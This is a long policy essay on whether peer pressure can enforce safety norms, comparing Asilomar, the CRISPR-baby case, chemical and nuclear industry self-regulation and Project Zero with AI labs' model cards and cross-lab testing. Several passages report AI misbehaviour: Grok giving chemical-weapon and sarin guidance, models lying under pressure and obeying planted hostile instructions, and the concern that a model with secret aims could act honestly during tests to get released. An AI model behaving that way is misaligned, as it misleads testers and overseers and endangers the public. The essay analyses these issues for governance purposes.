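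Several things made the moratorium easy to keep. The request was narrow, because the group had concluded, as Berg recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, that "not every conceivable experiment was dangerous", so biologists could carry on with most of their work. It was also short, since the promised meeting took place at Asilomar, California, seven months later. The people asking for restraint were leaders of the field who were giving up the same experiments, so nobody could easily accuse them of holding back competitors. And a scientist who cheated would have gained little, since she would have had to publish the forbidden experiment to get credit for it.

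The scientists also had a selfish reason to cooperate. *Trust in Science*, an article on later gene-editing debates, quotes Berg's recollection that they feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. This was a shared downside in the cooperation formula, because one accident could have led to legal restrictions on everyone.

Not all scientists favored caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier meeting in 1973 that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the search for ways to control cancer. He thought scientists who believed in that mission should accept some risk.

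About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes the two principles they adopted: researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk. Riskier experiments required stronger physical barriers and more severely weakened bacteria.

The NIH, which paid for much of American biology, then gave these principles force by issuing guidelines in June 1976 that its grantees had to follow. A university scientist who ignored them risked losing money as well as colleagues' respect. The rules did not bind companies that used only their own money. They also changed as opinion did. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the NIH relaxed them in December 1978 and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

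The guidelines came almost two years after Berg's letter, so they can't explain why scientists stopped in 1974. Scientists who depended on grants could probably guess, though, that funders would support the letter. Asilomar is good evidence that peers can maintain a brief, narrow pause, but much weaker evidence about sanctions, because there was no known offender to punish.

### The gene-edited babies

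More than forty years later, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. His target was CCR5, a gene the virus needs to infect cells. The fathers had HIV, but washing the sperm already prevented them from passing it on, so the children faced the dangers of editing for little medical benefit. Any changes could also pass to their descendants.

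Plenty of people knew. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first*, reports that Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, counted about 60 people outside the project who knew or suspected what was happening before the news broke. Their reactions differed a good deal:

- Michael Deem of Rice University, his former doctoral adviser, attended a meeting in June 2017 at which couples discussed joining the trial. So did Yu Jun, a Chinese genome scientist, who told Cohen that he had not known of any plan to implant edited embryos and that what happened in the room "was not my business".
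- Stephen Quake, a Stanford scientist who had supervised him, says that he discouraged the experiment and later urged his former student to get proper ethical approval. When he heard in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant, he sent congratulations.
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, replied to the same news that the experiment put the child's health at risk, and asked not to be "kept in the loop". He remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company, as Choi and Marchione (2019) report in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*.
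- William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, tried to talk him out of it.
- Steve Lombardi, a business consultant, looked for investors for a planned company in "genetic medical tourism".

None of them told the public. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) suggests several reasons. Scientists normally keep private messages about unpublished work confidential, and someone who leaked them might have got a reputation as a troublemaker and lost collaborators. Most of those who knew lived abroad, and an American had no obvious place to report an experiment in Shenzhen.

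Some may have thought the norm unclear, since a committee of the US national academies had said in early 2017 that trials of heritable gene editing "might be permitted" under strict conditions. Chen and colleagues are not persuaded by this sort of excuse. An international summit in 2015 had already called it irresponsible to go ahead before resolving the safety questions and reaching broad agreement in society. He Jiankui himself said much the same at a meeting in California, weeks before applying for ethical approval.

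Chen and colleagues argue that scientists had a professional duty to speak up, even at some personal sacrifice, and that those who kept quiet share a little of the blame. Publicity stopped the experiment immediately, so earlier disclosure might have prevented the births.

The trial became public in late November 2018, when a reporter for MIT Technology Review found a description of it in a Chinese registry. The Associated Press then reported that twin girls had been born. Scientists at a summit in Hong Kong that week denounced the work, and *The trust game* (Braun and Meacham, 2019) describes a statement in which 122 Chinese scientists called it a major blow to their country's life sciences. He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of a company he had founded. A year later, his paper on the twins was still unpublished. Several prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers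 Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. According to *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* (Williams), Rice University investigated Deem, who left in 2020; Deem's lawyers deny a report that he regularly received data from the trial.

China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos, but no explicit, binding law on editing the human genome. Guangdong provincial authorities investigated He Jiankui and accused him of forging ethical review papers. A third edited child had been born by 30 December 2019, when a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan, and gave the others lighter sentences.

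The scientific community therefore punished him severely, but too late. Chen and colleagues suggest that he may have been expecting applause, since state media had praised his earlier work and a leading party newspaper briefly celebrated the births as a breakthrough. If so, the threat of punishment could not have deterred him. The case is also biased evidence, because it is famous for having gone wrong. If a private warning has ever persuaded another scientist to abandon a similar plan, there may be no record of it.

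### Would the same pressure work on AI labs?

Academic scientists need their peers' approval to make a living, because peers review their papers and grant applications and decide whether to hire them. An AI lab needs capital, computing power and customers. It can release a model on its own website without a journal's approval, and its rivals don't decide whether it gets funding. Its researchers may still care about their standing among their peers, so peer pressure may work better on them than on the company.

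He Jiankui is a useful comparison because he resembled an AI founder more than most scientists do. He had generous government support and several companies, and described himself as a "research-type entrepreneur". Respected colleagues told him privately that he was making a mistake, but he went ahead. He could still lose his university post, so the scientific community had more power over him than it has over the chief executive of an AI lab.

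Scientists can also check one another's work. A published paper describes its methods so others can try to repeat the result. Likewise, anyone with access to a released AI model can test whether it will explain how to make a weapon, and a rival's researchers are well qualified to do so. But they can't check whether the lab skipped tests or examine models it hasn't released. The edited embryos were similarly hidden, and expert critics made no difference to the public until someone found the registry entry.

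Nothing like a retraction exists to confirm that a critic of an AI lab is right. Lu and colleagues measured what happens after a journal retracts a paper, when readers no longer need to judge the accusation for themselves. A complaint from a rival's employee is more like a comment on PubPeer, which the target can ignore or dispute. Outside scorecards are closer to a formal ruling, but nobody has to act on them.

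It would be worth AI labs copying how scientists treat self-reported error. If a lab could publish an embarrassing test result without losing much trust, it would have less reason to hide the next one. But the readers who didn't penalise scientists for reporting their own errors were mostly specialists, who could judge how serious an error was. A customer who reads that a model tried to deceive its testers may conclude that the model is worse than a competitor's, when the competitor didn't test for deception. Rival researchers could help by defending a lab that discloses a problem, as well as criticising one that discloses nothing.

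The survey by Koocher and Keith-Spiegel is the most encouraging of the studies, but most of the interventions it covers were private conversations between people who worked near each other. Someone at a rival lab seldom has the evidence for such a conversation. She is better placed in one respect, because people found it easier to challenge those they did not work with every day and the target is not her boss, but she might later want a job at the target's lab. The closest equivalent to the colleagues who intervened in the survey is another employee of the same lab, who can see the work but depends on the company for a salary.

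Asilomar's organisers had an easier task than anyone trying to restrain AI labs. They asked scientists to delay a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, when there was almost nothing to sell. Genentech, the company that did most to commercialise recombinant DNA, was founded a year after the conference. A frontier AI lab that waits seven months may lose the lead its investors paid for.

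## Have rival companies in other industries policed each other?

Companies have investors to satisfy, so they have more reason than scientists to put their own interests ahead of a shared norm. Rivals have still tried to police one another, usually after a disaster. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies with no connection to the plant found that the public distrusted them too.

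### A code without penalties

The industry's main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to sign up. The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to waste, but it set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each year, each company graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive.

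The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when the business professors King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested whether members were cleaning up faster than other chemical companies. American factories had been reporting their toxic releases to the government since 1987, and the researchers used these reports to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then measured how far each plant's pollution was above or below what they estimated was normal for its size and line of business that year.

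Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test, which in effect compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left. King and Lenox are cautious about saying the code did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace.

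King and Lenox give two reasons why a code without sanctions might turn out this way. The first, adverse selection, is that a company with a bad record gains the most from joining when outsiders can't check how members behave. After an accident, it can cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. A company with a good record gains less, because membership makes it look the same as companies with worse records. The second, moral hazard, is that a company that has joined can do the paperwork and skip the expensive parts of the code.

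The evidence for adverse selection is the weaker of the two. The first members were in Responsible Care mainly because they belonged to an association that made it compulsory, and King and Lenox found no later rush of dirty companies to join or clean ones to leave. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The code may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of 69 percent. Their method uses the fact that regulators' pressure over pollution pushed some companies to join, and assumes that this pressure did not affect accidents in any other way. That assumption may be wrong, since a plant under scrutiny may become more careful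 in general. When they instead compared members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates still suggest that the code reduced accidents, and companies have reasons of their own to prevent explosions that they don't have to cut routine emissions.

### Adding outside auditors

The association changed the program after this criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's vice president for Responsible Care said a modern management system had replaced the old codes. According to a federal report King cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program. From 2005, members had to get certified by an outside body.

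Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These results don't rule out a small benefit, but an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for managing its waste without confirming that the company produces less waste.

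The program is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) counts nearly 1,200 member facilities that undergo outside audits. It reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions had fallen 45 percent since 2017 and their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2 percent, while the number of facilities reporting those pollutants grew by 14 percent. Without figures for non-members, we can't tell how much the code contributed to these changes.

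### Sharing a reputation

Companies may have had a reason to keep the code even if it did nothing about pollution. When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one company hurts the reputation of them all. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), treat this shared reputation as a kind of common property, like a fishery. They cite research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company issuing the recall.

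To measure the damage in the chemical industry, Barnett and King took 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had killed or injured someone. They then looked at the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations over the five days after each accident, allowing for movements in the market as a whole. A company responsible for an average accident lost about 1.4 percent of its value. The losses of other companies in the same line of business changed over time:

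| Period | Average loss to other companies |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

In the late 1980s, an accident cost a company's competitors nearly as large a share of their value as it typically cost the company itself. The first figure is the least reliable, because only about 4 percent of the observations date from before Bhopal. Barnett and King also found little sign that investors had forgotten about Bhopal by the 1990s.

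An accident at a member of Responsible Care did less damage to the rest of the industry, whether or not the other companies belonged. Membership did not protect a company from the effects of other companies' accidents. Barnett and King think that members had reassured people by opening their plants to visitors and explaining accidents quickly, but they did not measure this directly.

A shared reputation gives rivals a reason to care about one another's conduct, but they can protect that reputation without making anyone safer. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who share a fishery have to save the fish, while a trade association can try to change public opinion instead. AI labs that feared the consequences of a competitor's accident could also choose between improving safety and influencing public opinion.

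### Inspectors from other power companies

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 left nuclear power companies in a similar position. That year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after the remark, and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

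INPO sends teams that include staff from other power companies to inspect its members' plants. They watch people work, compare what they see with INPO's standards, and present their findings to the inspected company's chief executive. In the 1980s INPO rated each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It kept the ratings from the public but disclosed them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those with badly run plants had to sit among peers who knew their ratings.

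A poor evaluation could also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies jointly own, insured them only if they let it see INPO's reports. The companies also faced a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes INPO as having "ample authority to bring pressure for change on individual members", but notes that the NRC has the statutory responsibility for oversight.

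### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of this arrangement came at Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that performance was declining, and told the company's top executives. A year later they returned ahead of schedule and gave the plant the lowest rating. Pate told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low", and in April 1986 he met the two top executives privately. The NRC was also pressing the company, issuing a critical assessment that June, and its chairman met the chief executive in November. INPO saw some improvement that autumn and raised the rating to 4.

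Meanwhile, operators were sleeping on duty. In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to help make its control-room staff more professional. The engineers told management what they saw. When that had no effect, they went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. Witnesses later told the company's own investigators about video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and about one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

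Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators, while INPO blamed headquarters. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan did not change its approach to management and that any improvement was unlikely to last. A five-member industry panel agreed. After another inspection in September, INPO put the plant back in the lowest category. The company let INPO see the investigators' interviews only after INPO insisted.

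In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He wanted the company to send copies to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and the insurer. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but that management accepted full responsibility and was looking outside the company for someone to run its nuclear operations. Austin and the chief executive left the company that year, and the first reactor restarted in 1989.

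INPO had identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but the company could disappoint its peers and keep the plant running. It also brushed off the NRC's criticism. The order to close changed its position, and that order resulted from a tip by control room workers, not from an inspection. INPO's inspectors had noticed poor supervision but don't seem to have caught anyone asleep.

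The peers contributed more after the shutdown. Pate could compare Philadelphia Electric with every other nuclear operator in the country, so the board had reason to believe him when he blamed the company's senior managers. But the NRC reached much the same view within weeks of his August briefing, and it could keep the plant closed until it was satisfied. The case is good evidence that peers can diagnose a problem and add to a regulator's pressure, but not that they could have forced the company to change alone.

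King and Lenox make a similar point about the industry as a whole, borrowing Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. In one case, they say, the NRC then did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown, whereas at Peach Bottom the shutdown came first.

People who wanted to copy INPO also wanted a strong regulator. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), a nuclear trade group's blog. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, had said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

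### Google's 90-day deadline

In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team of security researchers who look for unknown flaws in widely used software, much of it made by Google's competitors. The team has no trade association or regulator behind it. When it finds a flaw, it privately tells the company responsible and gives it 90 days to release a fix. After that, the team publishes the technical details, which can help customers protect themselves but can also help criminals attack them.

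In January 2015 Project Zero applied the rule to Microsoft, publishing a Windows flaw two days before the planned fix even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz, a security manager at Microsoft, complained that this felt less like a matter of principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer as a result. The team published three flaws in Apple's Mac software the same month. In February it began allowing an extra 14 days when a company had a fix on the way.

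Apple later objected to the content of a Google disclosure rather than its timing. In August 2019, Google's Project Zero described a group of websites that had been hacking visitors' iPhones. Apple had fixed the flaws in February, within about a week of hearing about them. It accused Google of giving a false impression of "mass exploitation", because the attack had involved fewer than a dozen websites with content related to China's Uyghur minority.

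Most companies meet the deadline. In a 2022 review of its records, Google said that companies had fixed 93 percent of the 376 flaws it reported to them under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The average fix took about 80 days in 2018 and 52 in 2021, when only one flaw missed both the deadline and the extra 14 days. From 2019 to 2021, Microsoft took an average of 83 days, Apple 69 and Google itself 44. The figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to Project Zero, because they include no comparison group of flaws without a deadline. Customers and other researchers were also pressing companies to move faster.

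Google has adjusted the rule several times. Since 2021, when a company fixes a flaw on time, the team has waited another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the update. If attackers are already using a flaw, the company gets seven days to fix it instead of 90. Under a trial that began in July 2025, the team publicly names the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details.

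The deadline avoids some of the problems that make rivals reluctant to punish one another. Google's customers use Windows and iPhones, so Google gains enough from safer software to pay for the team by itself. Because the rule is fixed in advance and covers Google's own products, a target has less reason to think Google is singling it out. Other experts can reproduce the flaw, so nobody has to take Google's word for it.

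### How the cases compare

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in the 1980s | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| What peers could see | Mostly companies' grades for themselves | Plants from the inside | Flaws in released software |
| Sanction | Embarrassment at meetings | A bad rating in front of other chief executives, and trouble with the insurer | Publication of the flaw |
| Exclusion | Possible but never used | Possible, and a threat to insurance | No group to exclude anyone from |
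| State backing | Public emissions data, but no enforcement of the code | A regulator that could close plants | None needed |

Project Zero shows that peers can impose a real penalty without state backing when they can prove a fault from outside and the remedy is clear. Nuclear safety depends on how people behave inside a plant, so INPO needed to get inside, and at Peach Bottom even that was not enough until the regulator acted. The chemical association had little independent information and no penalty it was willing to use.

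The threat of exclusion had little effect in the chemical industry, partly because companies could do comfortably without belonging to the association. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining it. Associations also want to keep their members, and Barnett and King suggest that weak enforcement may be necessary to attract them. SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* reports a demand for expulsion from outside the industry, in which 21 state legislators asked the American Chemistry Council to expel three companies for unethical behaviour.

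Large chemical companies may have been able to apply more pressure as customers, since losing sales would hurt a company more than being lectured at a meeting. They buy many of their materials from one another, and Barnett and King mention claims that big buyers pressed their suppliers to follow the code, though the evidence is only anecdotal.

AI labs are most like Project Zero's targets when they release a model. Their internal work is more like a control room, which competitors can't enter without permission. Even in a released model, a fault may be harder to agree on than a software flaw, which either lets an attacker in or doesn't. Experts can disagree, for example, about whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon.

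King and Lenox point out that government regulation limited competition among power companies, so a company could let a neighbour's engineers inspect its reactor without much fear of losing customers to that neighbour. Anyone proposing a similar standards body for AI has to explain why a lab would admit inspectors from the companies most eager to learn its methods.

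## Does public criticism from rivals change what a lab does?

A lab's competitors need its permission to inspect it, but their researchers can criticize it publicly without permission. In the best-known case where complaints seemed to work, xAI published Grok 4's missing system card six weeks after releasing the model.

### From Grok 4 to the first model card

xAI had started on a safety framework before anyone complained about Grok 4. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, listed tests for dangerous abilities but didn't settle the limits. For a test of practical virology, the limit was "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI promised an updated version within three months, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. AI Lab Watch is a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks the safety practices of leading labs.

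The update was overdue when xAI released Grok 4. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page for its cloud customers, gives the release date as 9 July. An earlier version of Grok had just praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised.

Besides complaining about the missing card, Boaz Barak wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" amplified the worst problems of emotional dependence on chatbots. Samuel Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI also had lapses, as Al-Sibai reports, but argued that they at least tested their models before release and wrote up what they found. He wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards.

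Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it was false to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Nolan reports that he gave no results, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

On 20 August, xAI published a model card and a framework. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) partly answered Marks's criticism. Grok 4 scored 60 percent or more on written questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while human experts averaged about 22 percent. xAI decided that results like these called for extra safeguards, and reported that it had put filters on all its products to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

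The filters may matter more than the model card. AI Lab Watch had found no meaningful safeguards in Grok 4 at its release. About a week after xAI announced the filters, the model still explained how to make the nerve gas sarin when asked directly. By the following week it refused. Stein-Perlman doubted that the new safeguards would stop a persistent user. xAI had not replied to his criticism, so it isn't clear whether the company was responding to him or finishing work already under way.

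### What the framework committed xAI to

In the framework, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on a public test called MASK.

MASK measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases on MASK, which was low enough to pass.

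xAI treated this as its release condition for loss of control, meaning the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. AI Lab Watch called that "crazy". A model with secret aims could behave honestly during the test to get itself released, and a model that fibs about mammoths because its instructions push it to sell tickets may have no secret aims at all. xAI had acknowledged part of the problem in the framework, noting that a model which recognises a test may change its behaviour.

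Stein-Perlman had other complaints:

- xAI claimed that its security would stop a motivated thief who lacked a government's backing, but offered no evidence. A week later Musk said that an engineer had downloaded the company's entire code base.
- The first version of the card credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with testing the model. Within two days xAI removed the institute's name without announcing the change, but kept the reassuring claim about hacking that rested on outside tests.
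- The card relied on safeguards to keep the model safe, but xAI didn't report any attempt by skilled testers to break them.

He concluded that the framework did very little to reduce risk. He is a harsh critic, but anyone can check his main objection to the MASK limit by reading the test questions.

xAI soon broke even these rules. The Information reported in September 2025 that it had violated the framework by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, within days of publishing it. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, the company rated the model a low risk. AI Lab Watch spotted the violation from xAI's own documents. Rivals had demanded the paperwork, but an independent watchdog did the work of checking it.

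### Later Grok models

xAI continued to publish model cards, releasing the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* in September 2025 and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* in November. The company now says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it normally publishes a detailed card for every frontier model.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, was more thorough than the first. xAI added an automated search for bad behaviour such as sabotage, and gave outside testers an early version of the model, though it didn't name them. The results were mixed.

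| Behaviour | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lied under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
| Agreed to harmful tasks when working as an agent | 14% | 30% |
| Obeyed hostile instructions planted in material it was using | 2% | 33% |
| Cooperated with misuse when its operator's instructions encouraged it | 16% | 32% |

The second and third rows combine figures from two cards, so some of the change may come from differences in how xAI ran the tests. xAI didn't show the older figures beside the new ones. It concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier models, and readers can question that conclusion only because xAI published both sets of results.

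xAI joined SpaceX in 2026 and renamed itself SpaceXAI, and by October it had changed again to the name in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). Its cards also changed. The Grok 4 card was almost entirely about risk. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company described the main purpose as being to detail the model's capabilities, and put pages of coding and office-work scores ahead of the safety results. The card is dated 14 July, six days after the launch reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

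SpaceXAI published its next model card on time. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the same day SiliconANGLE reported the release in *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Five days later the company corrected several results, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty. It announced new safeguards for Grok 4.7 and record scores for blocking malicious biology and hacking requests, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026).

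The June 2026 version of xAI's framework still made acceptable risk a condition of release, but its sections on weapons and loss of control no longer contained the two numerical limits (xAI, 2026). This may be an unintended effect of holding a company to its commitments, since a company can't be caught exceeding a limit it hasn't set. The following month, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, despite having published cards for nearly a year.

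### How much credit do the rivals deserve?

Criticism influenced xAI if it made the company do something it would not otherwise have done, or do it sooner. We can't observe what xAI would have done without Barak and Marks's criticism in July 2025, but there are at least four other possible explanations for what it did.

One explanation for xAI's framework and its August model card is that the company was keeping the promise it had made at Seoul. The February draft shows that a framework was on the way. But Nolan notes that xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests, so the promise had not been enough on its own. The draft also explains the eventual release of a framework better than it explains the release of a model card in August.

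Bad publicity may also explain the change. The Hitler posts made news around the world, which gave the company reason to look more responsible whatever its competitors said. The rivals' complaints were part of the same coverage, so their effect is almost impossible to isolate.

European law could also explain the timing. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, between the complaints and the card's release. Days earlier, xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. In the Grok 4 card, xAI specified that its results covered the versions available to customers "including in the EU". However, the code deals mainly with reports to regulators, so it doesn't fully explain why xAI published so much.

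California's law was still a bill in August. The California Assembly's analysis of it described a framework and a transparency report for each released model, which is roughly what xAI published. The governor signed the bill on 29 September. On 31 December, the day before the law took effect, xAI issued a revised framework in which it said it complied with the law (xAI, 2025). Here the law is a much stronger explanation than anything rivals did.

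Model cards have provided little evidence about peer pressure on xAI since January 2026, because California now requires a transparency report at or before a new model's release, according to the National Law Review. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The Grok 4.5 card would have been too late to meet this requirement, unless xAI had posted the required information elsewhere.

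The best remaining evidence for peer pressure is the four model cards xAI published from August to November 2025, but xAI was under other pressures at the time. Barak and Marks made the omission widely known and explained why it mattered. They may well have led xAI to publish the first card sooner, but there is little basis for saying they were the reason xAI published it, and even less for saying so of the later cards.

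### Late reports from Google and OpenAI

Marks's concession about Google and OpenAI referred to two episodes. They are a useful comparison because the best-publicised objections came from people who did not work for competitors.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, saying that the model was experimental and that a card would follow. A short one appeared about three weeks later, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, complained about how little it contained. Google published more detailed safety results at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

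When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that the model's improved performance made a report more important. OpenAI still did not publish a separate card, but in May it opened a web page of safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

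Two labs with better reputations than xAI also released models first and supplied some of the missing information later. They did this without a prominent campaign by rivals, which suggests that journalists, advocates and politicians can get a similar result. The comparison is rough, since Google had already said that a card was coming and OpenAI never accepted that it owed one. OpenAI's reply also exposed a gap in the norm. If a lab only has to publish cards for frontier models, and decides which models those are, it can avoid publishing a card by not calling the model frontier.

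### Criticising a lab with a good reputation

Critics of Grok 4 could point out that xAI had released it without a safety report. Anthropic publishes long safety reports, so rivals who criticize it have to argue that the evidence in them is too weak.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected to the tests Anthropic used to rule out that a model could automate AI research. Such a model could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to manage it, and Anthropic's framework would require stronger safeguards for it.

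Anthropic had thin evidence for its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer show what it could not do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

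People outside the labs had the same worry. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was "breaking down" and could not be trusted to make the right decision about the next one. Zvi also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who complained that Anthropic was assessing itself, that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first, and that colleagues might feel pressure to agree.

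Because so many people were making the same argument, it would be hard to credit Brown with any improvement in Anthropic's tests. His criticism was also unlikely to affect the release, because outsiders usually see a lab's evidence only when the model comes out.

Brown and the others could attack the survey because Anthropic had disclosed it. A lab that made the same judgement without explaining how would have given them less to criticise. Some critics recognised this, and one whom Zvi quotes credited Anthropic with publishing more detail than most companies would. But if criticism falls mainly on labs that disclose their weak points, it gives them a reason to disclose less.

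Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, criticised Anthropic's governance in June 2026. Governance is harder for rivals to press a lab on than a missing report, which the lab can publish to settle the complaint. Labs have no common standard for how a company should make decisions about dangerous models, and outsiders seldom see those decisions being made.

### Testing a rival's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more cooperative approach in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

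Both companies' models did poorly on some of the tests. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them but also made up more answers. The Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but somewhat easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking their rules.

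Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as making drugs or planning attacks. It also reported that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most of the tests. A company interested only in marketing would probably not have published that second finding.

Test results are more persuasive than a hostile post because the lab being tested can examine them and has agreed to the testing. But a careless lab can refuse to take part. The tests covered only models that customers could already use, so neither company learned much about what the other was developing or how carefully it had tested its models before release.

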